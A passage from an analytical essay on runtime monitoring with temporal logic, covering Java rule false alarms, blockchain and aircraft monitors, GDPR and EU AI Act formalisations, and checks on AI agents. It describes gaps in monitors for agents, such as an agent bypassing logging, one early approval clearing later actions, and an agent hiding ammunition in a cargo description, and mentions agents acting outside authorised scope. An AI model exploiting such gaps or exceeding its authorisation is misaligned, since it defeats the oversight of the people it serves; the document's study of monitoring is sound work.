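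Another rule requires a program to flush a data stream before reading the result. Flushing pushes out any data still waiting in the stream. In one project the code did flush the stream, but it referred to the stream by a more general type than the rule's author had expected, so the monitor never received the flush event and reported a violation. This labelling error occurred even though every event in this setting is an exact method call. It also misled the reviewers, who reported a bug before a developer pointed out that the flush was already there.

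About a fifth of the false alarms came from two rules against pointless "close" calls, such as closing a stream that is already closed. The monitor and the labels were both correct in these cases, because the code broke the rule as written but doing so could not cause harm.

Mining could also turn a habit of the recorded programs into a requirement. One mined rule forbade checking twice in a row whether an iterator had another item, which is safe. The researchers had started with 223 mined rules and dropped 206 before the experiment, some because they imposed an order on unrelated operations. Rules mined from agent traces could go wrong in the same way. If every recorded agent happened to check the account balance before paying, a miner might produce a rule requiring the check.

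An operator could not have avoided the false alarms by keeping only the rules marked as most serious. The people who wrote the rules by hand had graded each one as an error, a warning or a suggestion. In the inspected sample, 91% of the alarms from "error" rules were false, compared with 77% for "warning" rules and 88% for "suggestion" rules. Legunsen and colleagues suggest grading rules by how they perform in the field instead of by the wording of the documentation.

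### What developers did with the bug reports

The 114 violations that the reviewers judged to be real bugs came from 97 distinct bugs, because some projects shared library code. Developers had already fixed two. The researchers reported the other 95, and by the time of the extended study developers had accepted 76 reports and rejected three, with 16 pending. The rules therefore found dozens of problems that developers were willing to fix, despite a very high false-alarm rate.

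Acceptance is a fairly lenient test of whether a bug is real. Legunsen and colleagues sent developers a finished fix with an explanation, which takes little effort to accept. A developer of the date library joda-time doubted that one of the flush fixes was needed but accepted it, reasoning that it would do no harm. Joda-time also accounted for 40 of the 110 bugs found by hand-written rules. Thirty-three of its bugs were in tests that repeated similar code, and the researchers calculate that the library's total would have been only four if those tests had shared one method.

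The rejected reports involved facts that the monitor's events left out. In one project, the alleged bug was in code that runs only during setup, when the documentation tells users not to run multiple threads. In another, the parser guaranteed that the input was valid before it reached the flagged line. A reviewer of an agent's payments would see similar cases, where a flagged payment is justified by a contract that isn't in the trace.

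Three years after the main experiment, the researchers removed 21 faulty rules and used the remaining 161 to monitor 18 larger and better-maintained projects. They inspected all 742 violations, and about 86% were false alarms. The replication supports the original rate, but developers were less receptive to the reports. At the time of writing, they had accepted 13 and rejected 16. Fifteen of the rejections came from a single project, where at least two developers thought the changes were a good idea but decided the extra checks would clutter their code.

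The group also filed 23 bug reports about the rules themselves. In separate work, it has developed ways to monitor a program with less overhead as it changes from version to version. This makes frequent monitoring more practical, but bad rules still produce false alarms.

### Eight rules for a blockchain

Rules written for one system can take account of how it works, which general library rules cannot. *Monitoring the Internet Computer*, by Basin, Dietiker and colleagues, presents such rules for a blockchain platform that runs applications on more than 1,200 machines. The machines are grouped into subnets, currently of 13 to 40 each. Machines in a subnet all run the same applications and must agree on each new block of requests. The whole platform produces about 1,500 log entries a second, or more than 400 GB a day.

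The researchers worked with the platform's engineers and wrote eight MFOTL rules for MonPoly to check:

| Subject | What counts as a violation | Allowance for normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Log levels | A machine writes an "error" or "critical" entry | Ignores machines no longer in service |
| Logging frequency | A machine logs much more or less than the median for its subnet | Smooths over several overlapping time intervals |
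| Progress | The next block comes more than 80 seconds after the last | Ignores periods when the subnet's membership is changing |
| Agreement | Two machines in a subnet finalise different blocks at the same position | None |
| Recovery | A machine's data diverges from the others' and stays that way until the test ends | Allows any delay before the end |
| Validation | At least a third of a subnet's machines still haven't validated a new block when the time limit expires | A set time limit |
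| Connections | A machine from outside the subnet tries to connect | Ignores machines that shared the subnet in the last 15 minutes |
| Reboots | A data centre has more than two unplanned reboots in 30 minutes | Tolerates two |

Most of these allowances prevent false alarms but also let some real problems go undetected. Blocks normally arrive about a second apart, so a limit of 80 seconds will rarely cause a false alarm, but a subnet could run at a fiftieth of its normal speed without breaking the rule. A machine that turns hostile just after leaving a subnet can attempt connections for 15 minutes without raising an alarm.

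The progress rule's formula compares the times of two consecutive blocks, so it reports a delay only when the next block arrives. If a subnet stopped producing blocks for good, the formula would never report a violation, which shows that a precise formula can miss the most extreme version of the problem it describes. The platform has separate alerts for a drop in the rate of block production, which would cover that case.

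The researchers ran the rules on 67 logs from system tests and on three hours of the production log, which preprocessing reduced from 16.9 million entries to 1.55 million relevant events. Only four of the eight rules could run on the production log, because the others depend on detailed debugging entries that the live system doesn't record. MonPoly could check only two of those four in real time, the rules on log levels and reboots. The agreement rule, which expresses the platform's central correctness property, could run only on the test logs.

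Basin and colleagues sorted the violations into real bugs, rules that were imprecise because the team had misunderstood the system, and mistakes in the formulas. They report that all three occurred but give no totals, so the study provides no false-alarm rate to compare with the Java figures. They found more kinds of real bugs while developing the rules than while monitoring the final versions. The early rules may have found the easy bugs first, writing the rules may have made people examine the system more closely, or some of the allowances that removed false alarms may also have removed alarms about real bugs. Without counts, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

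### Revising the rules and the logs

The researchers developed each rule for the blockchain over several rounds. They started with a sentence in English, found that the log lacked some of the necessary information, asked the engineers to add it, ran a draft formula on sample logs and revised the formula after studying the violations. They dropped a rule if the engineers considered the extra logging infeasible, so the choice of the final eight rules depended partly on what was convenient to record.

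Defining the rules took more than one kind of expertise. Christian Colombo and Gordon Pace, who monitored financial transaction systems, argued that a quality-assurance team, not the developers, should define them. Basin and colleagues agree only in part, since they got their rules from engineers trained in formal methods but still needed the developers to explain what individual log entries meant. They found it harder to make a rule precise, even in English, than to translate the precise version into logic.

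A rule can stop working when someone rewords a log message, because the program that turns messages into events no longer recognises the entry. Developers usually write these messages for people to read and feel free to change the wording. A failure is harder to notice when a developer moves an unchanged message to another place in the code, because the text still matches. If an agent logs "payment sent" after the bank's confirmation and a developer moves that line to before it, the monitor will count failed payments as successful.

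The blockchain team added tests that run the relevant code and check that the monitor's preprocessor can still read the messages. Basin and colleagues also recommend structured log entries with fixed types, so that a mismatch causes an error before the software is released. They know of no general way to detect a change in an entry's meaning. The same risk probably applies to agents, whose tools and prompts change often.

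### Missing entries and uncertain order

Even a log in the right format can be incomplete. A lost message can hide a violation or create a false alarm, depending on where the missing event appears in the formula. The table shows this for two rules from earlier sections, the payee rule and the rule that the agent must pay every invoice within 30 days:

| Problem in the log | Payee rule | 30-day invoice rule |
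|---|---|---|
| The approval is missing | False alarm at the transfer | No effect |
| The payment is missing | An unapproved payment goes unreported | False alarm when the deadline passes |
| The invoice is missing | No effect | An unpaid bill goes unreported |
| The approval came first but arrives after the transfer | False alarm | No effect |
| The transfer came first but arrives after the approval | A violation goes unreported | No effect |

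The same lost payment record causes a missed violation under one rule and a false alarm under the other, so an operator can't assume that gaps in the log always make a monitor too lenient or always make it too strict.

The absence of log messages can also be hard to express in a formula. Basin and colleagues wanted to count each machine's log messages over a period to detect machines that had stopped logging. In MFOTL, a count grouped by machine returns no row for a machine with no messages, instead of the zero a reader would expect, so the rule would have missed those machines. They fixed this by adding a zero for every machine that was supposed to be active. A monitor for a fleet of agents would need a similar list of agents that should be active, because an agent that has bypassed the logging system also produces no entries.

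When several computers keep their own logs, the order of events may be unknown. Basin, Harvan and colleagues faced this problem when they monitored compliance with Nokia's rules on data use across three databases (*Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems*, 2013). *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2011) describes the engineering needed to monitor an existing application with millions of log entries a day. The main difficulty was that several actions could have the same timestamp. Ten such actions have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so checking them all is rarely practical.

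The Nokia study dealt with this by limiting itself to rules whose verdict doesn't depend on the order of simultaneous events. The payee rule isn't one of them. Suppose the log records time in whole seconds, and an approval and a transfer for Acme are both stamped 10:00:00. If the merged log lists the approval first, the transfer complies, and if it lists the transfer first, the rule is broken. There are two ways to rewrite the rule so that the order stops mattering:

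- Strict: □∀p (transfer(p) → ◆[1s,∞) approved(p))
- Lenient: □∀p (transfer(p) → (◆approved(p) ∨ ◇[0,0] approved(p)))

The strict version requires the approval to be at least a second old, so it flags a payment sent half a second after a genuine approval. The lenient version accepts any approval with the same timestamp as the payment, even if the approval came half a second later. The strict version flags almost no legitimate payments when an agent needs minutes to get an answer from a manager, but it could flag most of the legitimate traffic between two programs that exchange messages in milliseconds.

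Events may also arrive late or never. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, uses the word "trace" only for a record whose order matches what happened, and notes that most distributed systems don't supply one. Most of the group's tools assume such a trace, but two accept events in any order. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents an approach meant for systems that send events over channels that can delay or lose messages.

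Waiting for late entries is a simpler remedy when the check happens after the fact. An auditor who reads yesterday's log can sort it by time and will rarely miss an entry that was a few minutes late. A gate that must decide on a transfer immediately can't wait long. It must either refuse the payment until the approval arrives or risk letting a bad one through. If each agent numbers its events, a gap in the numbers at least shows that an event is missing, and the monitor could then withhold its verdict on the affected payees.

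Checking after the fact also suits very large logs. According to Harvan, big cloud systems log terabytes or even petabytes of actions a day. Basin (2014) describes a way to cut such a log into *slices* that separate computers can check independently. Google supported the work, and the group monitored the company's network security rules. For the payee rule, one slice could contain every event about Acme and another every event about Birch. This method depends on accurate labels, however. If a log entry names the wrong payee, the approval and the transfer end up in different slices, and the computer checking the transfer reports a violation.

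### Monitors on aircraft

Unmanned aircraft give a monitor an easier labelling problem, because many of their rules concern numbers from sensors. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, describe R2U2, a monitor that engineers first designed for NASA's Swift, an experimental electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. Its rules came from the requirements of NASA and the US aviation regulator. Some check that a single reading is in range, others compare readings from different sensors, and others express flight rules. One requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command:

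□(takeoff → ◇[0,40s] altitude ≥ 600).

A monitor can evaluate "altitude ≥ 600" with a simple comparison, but it may need a language model to evaluate "the manager approved this payment". The altitude sensor may be faulty, though, so the designers cross-check its readings against other data. In an example from Schirmer and colleagues, the altitude must start rising within three seconds after the aircraft receives a command to climb. R2U2 also passes its verdicts to a probabilistic model that helps diagnose which component has failed.

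As with the invoice deadline, a monitor can't enforce the takeoff rule by blocking actions. In an aviation design from the standards body ASTM International, a monitor that detects a violation instead switches control from the complex software to a simpler recovery program that engineers have already shown to be reliable. That program might make a drone hold its position or land. Office agents rarely have an equivalent, because no simple program can take over tasks such as a half-finished negotiation with a supplier.

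Aircraft rules can still be specified incorrectly. A takeoff that a pilot cancels after ten seconds for a good reason violates the rule above. Schirmer and colleagues also use the formula "¬dangerous_cmd until altitude ≥ 200 m" to require that no dangerous command come before the aircraft reaches 200 metres. A flight that stays below 200 metres violates this formula even if nobody gives a dangerous command, which is the "until" error from *Little Tricky Logic*.

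Another tool, RTLola, monitors the conditions of an operator's permission to fly, such as a virtual boundary around a field. An earlier study that Schirmer and colleagues cite found that RTLola's rules were shorter, more precise and easier to maintain than hand-written monitoring code. This is evidence that a formal language is convenient, but it doesn't show how often such monitors raise false alarms in flight or how many dangerous situations they catch.

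### Violations that no rule described

When a monitor raises an alarm, people can investigate it, and over time they learn which rules are unreliable and how much work it takes to keep them current. A harmful event that breaks no rule raises no alarm to investigate. In the main Java experiment, 101 of the 200 projects had no violations of the rules the researchers inspected, but they may still have had many bugs of other kinds. Another 119 rules never fired, which could mean the programs obeyed them or the tests never used the relevant part of the library.

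A monitor can also miss violations of the rules it checks. After one report about the flush rule, the developers of Apache Gora searched their own code and found more places with the same pattern, which the monitor had not flagged because no test had run that code. A study of live agents would have the same limitation. If no supplier sent a forged invoice during the study, it would provide little evidence of how the rules handle forgeries.

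Reviewers can estimate how much harm a monitor misses by checking a random sample of the agent sessions it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 such sessions and found no harm, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one unflagged session in 1,000 is harmful, assuming they would recognise harm when they saw it. Reading them would take 250 hours at the five minutes per session assumed earlier. None of the Java figures come from such a sample, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

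### How little is known about agents in the field

For conventional systems, Basin and colleagues searched five conferences and two journals and found 33 papers with monitoring case studies that used temporal logic. The systems monitored in this literature include an online payment service with millions of credit cards, a research vehicle and an apartment with 27 sensors. There is much less evidence on language-model agents, and almost all of it comes from recorded benchmarks and simulated workplaces. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes how language models could draft rules and predict events for temporal monitors, which would in turn check the models' actions. The paper is a research agenda without field data, and it lists trust in generated rules, speed and accountability among the unsolved problems.

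In 2026, AI developers published incident reports describing agents that acted outside their authorised scope despite technical restrictions. The reports show that the problem occurs outside simulations. But they cover only events that somebody noticed, so even a large collection of them couldn't be used to calculate a temporal monitor's false-alarm rate or the share of violations it would have caught.

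The rates for agents could be higher or lower than the Java rates. Agent monitors have to interpret conversations, so their labels should be less accurate than labels for method calls. But a firm can write payment rules to fit its own procedures, while a library rule has to suit every program that uses the library. A comparable study of agents would need a fixed set of rules, several months of real work and a person who can judge each alarm. The project's developer judged the alarms in the Java study, but for a payment agent it would have to be someone who knows whether the firm owed the money.

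## Case studies that turn laws and company rules into checks

An alarm about a payment is usually either right or wrong, because the firm either owed the money or didn't. Laws and company policies are less clear-cut because they are written for people and use words such as "effective" and "undue delay", which readers have to interpret case by case. Anyone who turns such a text into a check has to choose an interpretation in advance, and different people choose differently, even when the law is only a posted speed limit.

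### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers were given a sensor's record of a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and a file of the speed limits. Each worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks.

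All the programs used the same numbers, but the results could hardly have differed more. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, an article on an Oxford philosophy blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A short invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and ten readings in a row are 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 51, 49, 58, 59 and 50:

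| What counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 6 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| Each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 0 |

A monitor for □¬speeding would report "violated" at the second reading, and that verdict would be final. But the verdict wouldn't settle how many offences the driver had committed, which determines the fine. Company rules leave the same question open. If an agent exceeds its daily spending limit and then makes five more payments, the firm has to decide whether that is one breach or six.

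Part of the spread in the experiment came from the instructions. Some programmers had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. The programmers had no legal training, so the experiment shows what can happen when programmers fill gaps in a law, but not how much traffic lawyers would disagree.

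Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Their reluctance is understandable, since drivers can't control their speed exactly. On hilly stretches, the test car went over the speed limit even with cruise control set to it.

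*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that perfect enforcement can do harm because lawmakers wrote many laws expecting officers to be lenient. If police usually ignore the first 5 mph over a 50 mph limit, a program that tickets drivers at 51 enforces a stricter rule than drivers are used to, although the text of the law hasn't changed. Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human judgement, and some inefficiency, at another. Many red-light cameras already ignore cars that enter the junction in the first 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of red. The formula □(red_light → stop) has no grace period, so its author would have to choose one.

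Leniency also has a drawback, because an officer can be lenient with some drivers and strict with others. People at the conference asked whether a system with human error, bias and corruption was better than a rigid one. A program with a 5 mph tolerance at least applies it to every driver equally. But someone has to write that tolerance down, and few governments would want to publish that they enforce a 50 mph limit only above 55 mph.

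### Traffic rules in temporal logic

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) formalised German traffic rules for self-driving cars. They first wrote abstract temporal formulas and then defined the atomic propositions separately, because the law uses phrases such as "safe distance", whereas a monitor needs positions, speeds and accelerations.

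A rule such as □(following → safe_distance) looks complete, but most of its legal content is in the definition of "safe_distance". Suppose that two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and the one in front brakes hard. The gap that the second car needs to avoid a collision depends on what the author assumes about its driver and brakes:

| Reaction time | Braking, front car | Braking, rear car | Gap needed |
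|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 second | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 49 m |
| 2 seconds | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |

A car that stays 45 metres behind complies with the rule under the first set of assumptions and breaks it under the other two, although the formula is the same in all three.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) bases its rules on the German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and tests them on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Court decisions are useful because judges have already settled what some of the vague terms mean, but a new law or a company's internal policy has no such record.

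Software already checks whether truck drivers comply with the law on driving and rest times, using records from a tachograph in the truck. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds the tachograph regulation often unclear, so programmers rather than legislators decide what is legally correct. It argues that laws of this kind should be as precise as a mathematical text, and it raises the possibility of making the algorithm itself the official law. The program would then match the law by definition, but it could still fail to achieve the law's goal, which is presumably to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Any bug would also have legal force until someone amended the law.

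### Which GDPR duties became formulas

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on how organisations may process personal data. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, went through its 99 articles and turned parts of eight of them into MFOTL formulas. They chose duties that link one observable action to another, such as a request to delete data and the deletion itself. Their reasons for leaving out the rest fall into three groups:

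| Treatment | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Became formulas | Legal basis for processing (Article 6(1)), withdrawal of consent (7(3)), access (15(1)), erasure (17(1–2)) | The log can show both the trigger and the response |
| Left out | Supervisory authorities (51–62), remedies and penalties (77–84) | These articles don't bear on whether a particular organisation complies |
| Left out | Security (32), notification of data breaches (33–34), data protection officers (35–39) | These duties concern the organisation more than its routine data processing |
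| Left out | Accurate data (5(1d)), transparency (12), profiling (22) | Someone has to interpret content or circumstances |

The logic can express some of the omitted duties. Article 33 generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities, which fits the pattern □(breach_known → ◇[0,72h] reported). Arfelt and colleagues left it out because such actions don't happen at scale, so automating the check would gain little. The duties in the last row are harder to check, because a log can record that a company sent a customer a privacy notice, but a formula about events can't show whether the notice was clear or true.

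The same limit affects the duties that did become formulas. Under Article 6(1), an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract that makes the processing necessary. Leaving out the identifier for the individual piece of data, the formula is

□∀s∀c (use(s, c) → ◆(consent(s, c) ∨ legal_ground(s, c))),

where *s* is a person and *c* a category of data, such as addresses. The event "legal_ground" means only that the organisation has *claimed* a legal basis. Arfelt and colleagues say plainly that they can't verify whether the claim would hold up in court. A company could therefore satisfy the formula with a script that logs a claim for every customer and every category on the day an account opens.

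The formula for withdrawn consent uses the operator "since" (S). φ S ψ means that ψ held at some earlier point and φ has held ever since. In the same notation, the rule is

□∀s∀c (use(s, c) → (◆legal_ground(s, c) ∨ (¬revoked(s, c) S consent(s, c)))).

If Alice consents in January, withdraws her consent in March and finds her address in use in April, the second half of the condition is false. The monitor then reports a violation, unless the company had ever claimed a legal basis, which makes the first half true. The formula has no event for the end of a legal basis, so a contract that expired five years ago would still count as one.

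Deadlines bring in smaller discrepancies. For the right of access, Arfelt and colleagues give a simplified formula that allows 30 days for a response. The GDPR allows one month, which isn't the same:

| Request arrives | Response | Under the GDPR | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 1 August (day 31) | in time | violated |
| 31 January | 1 March (day 29, or 30 in a leap year) | late | holds |

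An organisation may also take two more months if a request is complex, and it must always respond "without undue delay". An engineer could correct the month with a calendar function and add an event for the extension, but the text sets no numerical threshold for undue delay.

Arfelt and colleagues propose that human auditors read a sample of the notices and documents while the monitor checks that every required message and deletion took place. This division of labour seems sensible, because a person can't check millions of log entries and the monitor did find actual violations in a log from industry. The auditors' reading is still necessary, because a report of "no violations" from the monitor alone shows only that the required messages and deletions happened on time, not that the notices and documents say what they should.

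### From monitoring to enforcement

François Hublet, David Basin and Srđan Krstić went further and enforced a similar core of GDPR duties in web applications. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) explains what such enforcement needs. The enforcer can stop the system from using data if the system always asks permission first, and it can *cause* an action, such as deleting a customer's records, if the system gives it a command to do so.

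The second ability partly makes up for the fact that blocking can't fix an omission. Deletion is well suited to it because the enforcer needs little more than the records' identifiers. Answering an access request is harder because someone has to gather the right data and check that it reveals nothing about other people. Even deletion has exceptions in the GDPR. A company may have to keep an invoice for the tax authorities after the customer asks for erasure, and an enforcer without that exception would destroy a record the law requires.

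Hublet and colleagues list four requirements for a formal version of a law:

- An enforcer must be able to guarantee it.
- The real system must report, and where necessary stop or perform, the actions it mentions.
- It must capture an acceptable reading of the law.
- Technical and legal experts must both be able to understand it.

A program can check only the first requirement. The third needs a legal expert, and their own preliminary case study, part of a master's thesis, didn't involve one. They started from DAPRECO, an earlier collection of more than 900 formulas that its creators claim covers most of the GDPR, and found inaccuracies in it. Their corrections may well be right, but a lawyer still needs to review them.

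Much of the GDPR can be written in logic but not confirmed from a system log, as the difference between 900 formulas and parts of eight articles illustrates. The size of a formal specification is therefore a poor guide to how much of the law a monitor checks.

A single missing argument can change a legal rule. Hublet and colleagues illustrate their language with a policy that ties consent to a person, an application and a purpose, but not to a category of data. The formula of Arfelt and colleagues does the reverse. Suppose Alice agrees that a shop may use her address for deliveries:

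| Later use of Alice's data | Consent tied to category | Consent tied to purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her address, for deliveries | allowed | allowed |
| Her address, for advertising | allowed | blocked |
| Her birthday, for deliveries | blocked | allowed |

Under the GDPR, consent is given "for one or more specific purposes", so the first formula is too lax about advertising. A version with both arguments would block both unwanted uses. Neither formula was meant as a final encoding, but a final encoding could easily contain the same mistake.

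### Military rules about places

In their evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues deal with rules for military staff, which cover classified information, the laws of war and the protection of medical transport. They split each rule into up to three parts, which concern places, order and timing, and the meaning of text. One of their examples needs all three. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

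1. It requests the medical marking and receives it.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

A monitor can refuse the fourth call only if it uses the description, a record of the marking and the aircraft's position. The flight may amount to *perfidy*, a war crime that involves abusing the enemy's trust in a protected status, but this depends on intent. Kekatos and colleagues say that a monitor can't establish intent, so theirs refuses the flight on the observable facts alone. Those facts are enough to prevent the flight, although a conviction would also require proof of intent.

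Their most distinctive claim is that first-order temporal specifications can't, in general, cover duties about location. An example is the earlier rule against any chain of open channels between a casualty record and an unauthorised partner. For chains of one or two links, a formula is easy to write:

open(a, b) ∨ ∃c (open(a, c) ∧ open(c, b)).

This formula misses a chain of three links. Adding a clause for three links still leaves a chain of four undetected, and the same problem recurs with each added clause.

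This limitation applies more to the formula than to the monitor. An engineer could have the labelling function search the network and return one proposition, "an unauthorised partner can reach this record", which would make the temporal rule trivial. Kekatos and colleagues instead run the search in a separate monitor and combine the verdicts. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the temporal formula won't see the network search, which does most of the checking.

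Distance rules also depend on interpretation. In one scenario, a landing zone must be at least 4 km from a threat. One candidate is 3 km away with a clear line of sight to the threat, and another is 2.5 km away but hidden behind terrain. The monitor measures distance only along exposed paths, so it rejects the first and accepts the second. A commander who meant 4 km literally would reject both.

In simulation, the three kinds of check together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while any one or two of them let a substantial share succeed. Kekatos and colleagues designed both the rules and the simulations, so this result is weak evidence of how the checks would handle attacks designed by others. They also report that the protection fails if the monitor doesn't cover all the agent's tools or if someone can forge the evidence.

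### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. Kaptein and colleagues map this duty and several others to runtime checks. Under their proposal, the agent pauses before a high-risk action, a person sees the relevant context, and the run continues once that person has decided. For an agent that handles loan applications, this becomes

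□∀x (decide(x) → ◆approved(x)).

A monitor can enforce this formula, but a trace can satisfy it even when the oversight is ineffective. If the agent proposes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after three seconds every time takes 20 minutes to review all 400, and every trace satisfies the formula.

Extra conditions don't help much. If the rule requires at least a minute between the proposal and the approval, the reviewer can wait a minute without reading the proposal. A quota of rejections would push a conscientious reviewer to reject good proposals. An approval rate of 100% doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless either, because all 400 proposals may have been sound. Whether oversight is effective depends partly on what the reviewer *would* do with a bad proposal, and a log with no bad proposals contains no evidence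 of that. As with the email and the confidential file, the answer depends on runs that didn't happen.

A bank could test its approval step by mixing in applications with known errors. If a reviewer approved 45 out of 50 such applications, the step would be catching about 10% of errors of that kind. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, but this test measures the goal more directly than the formula does.

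Besides approval, Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. A log can show that the reviewer finished a training course or that the stop button worked in a drill, but not that the reviewer understood the course.

Kaptein and colleagues write that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose", and they warn that a reviewer under time pressure may approve actions without examining them. Their sample policy is still weaker than the loan formula. It treats an external action as a violation only if no human approval appears earlier in the run. This is like the payee rule with the payee condition removed, so an approval for a harmless email would also clear every external action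 that followed.

The rest of their mapping has similar gaps:

| Article | Duty | Proposed check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risk throughout the system's life | Compare violation scores with a risk budget | Nobody has shown that the scores match real violation rates |
| 12 | Keep automatic logs | Record every step, score and decision | The log contains the sensitive data it is meant to protect |
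| 13 and 16 | Provide transparency and documentation | Refuse to start an agent whose purpose, risk class or owner is missing | Any text in the field passes |
| 15 | Resist manipulation | Require a personal-data check before any action on such data | One early check clears all later actions |

Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge the gaps for Articles 9 and 12. The other two gaps follow from how they define the checks. They also say that regulators and practitioners are still working out how the Act applies to agents, so the mapping is a proposal, not an accepted route to compliance.

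Two of the three authors, Maurits Kaptein and Vassilis-Javed Khan, list Kyvvu as an affiliation, and the paper presents that company's product as its reference implementation. They therefore have a commercial interest in concluding that the Act calls for this kind of system. The paper reports no experiment that could test this conclusion independently, but it lists the framework's open problems at length.

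The paper, from March 2026, says that the duties for high-risk systems take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has since postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

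### Combining the scores of several rules

A company will usually run many rules at once, and Kaptein and colleagues propose a way to combine them. Each rule *j* gives a proposed action a score π_j between 0 and 1, which they define as the probability that the action violates the rule. The combined score is

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the rules are multiplied together. If each rule has a 5% chance of violation, the chance that the action satisfies all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself once per rule:

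| Number of rules, each scoring 0.05 | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

With twenty rules, an action rated 95% safe under each rule gets a combined risk score of 0.64. If the company blocks anything above 0.5, the fourteenth rule pushes the action over that limit. The employee who added that rule may have tested it alone and found nothing wrong.

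Kaptein and colleagues write that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of rules, but later list such growth among their open problems. The growth would be correct if violations were independent, since twenty independent 5% risks combine to 64%. But company rules tend to overlap. If all twenty check in different ways whether an email leaks customer data, they will mostly be right or wrong together, and the true risk could be close to 5%. Even duplicating a single rule that scores 0.3 raises the combined score from 0.3 to 0.51.

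The scores in Kyvvu's system indicate how serious a concern is. They are not yet probabilities, and Kaptein and colleagues say that nobody has the labelled data to calibrate them. One sample policy divides the sensitivity of the data an agent has read by the maximum on the scale. A file at level 2 of 4 gives 0.5, which means that the data is moderately sensitive, not that half of these emails are violations. Another score rises steadily with the number of steps. If the limit is 100 steps, an email sent after reading that file has a combined score of 0.55 at step 10 and 0.80 at step 60. With a threshold of 0.75, the same email would pass at step 10 and fail at step 60.

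Most of their sample policies avoid this by returning only 0 or 1. The formula then reduces to "block if any rule is broken", so adding rules has no effect unless one of them is broken.

The risk budget is also flawed because it counts only the score at each task's last step. Suppose an agent emails out moderately sensitive data at step 5, with a score below the blocking threshold, and finishes by saving an internal note. The data policy gives the note a score of 0, so the email adds nothing to the total. A company that used the budget as evidence of risk management under Article 9 could miss its most important breaches.

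Kaptein and colleagues recommend a trial period for new rules, in which the system records the scores without acting on them. This would reveal a rule that suddenly pushes ordinary work over the threshold. Someone still has to review the work to learn whether it was harmful.

### The formalism trap

Critics can cite all of these cases as evidence for a broader objection. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a *formalism trap* in research on fair machine learning, in which researchers treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, even though the concept depends on context and procedure and people can legitimately dispute it. "Effective oversight" and "undue delay" are concepts of this kind. A formula fixes one reading, and engineers may have chosen it without the authority to do so. Once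 a company reports its compliance as a number, its staff also have a reason to improve the number instead of the outcome, as the three-second reviewer does.

Defenders of formal rules can reply that someone has to interpret the law anyway, and a formula at least makes the interpretation visible. Anyone who reads the GDPR formulas can see that under them an old claim of legal grounds never expires, and can object. An equivalent assumption is much harder to find in a language model that judges compliance from a prompt, or in the habits of a compliance department. Shay and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the speed-limit experiment. They recommended that the code be open to examination and that a body set standards for automated enforcement.

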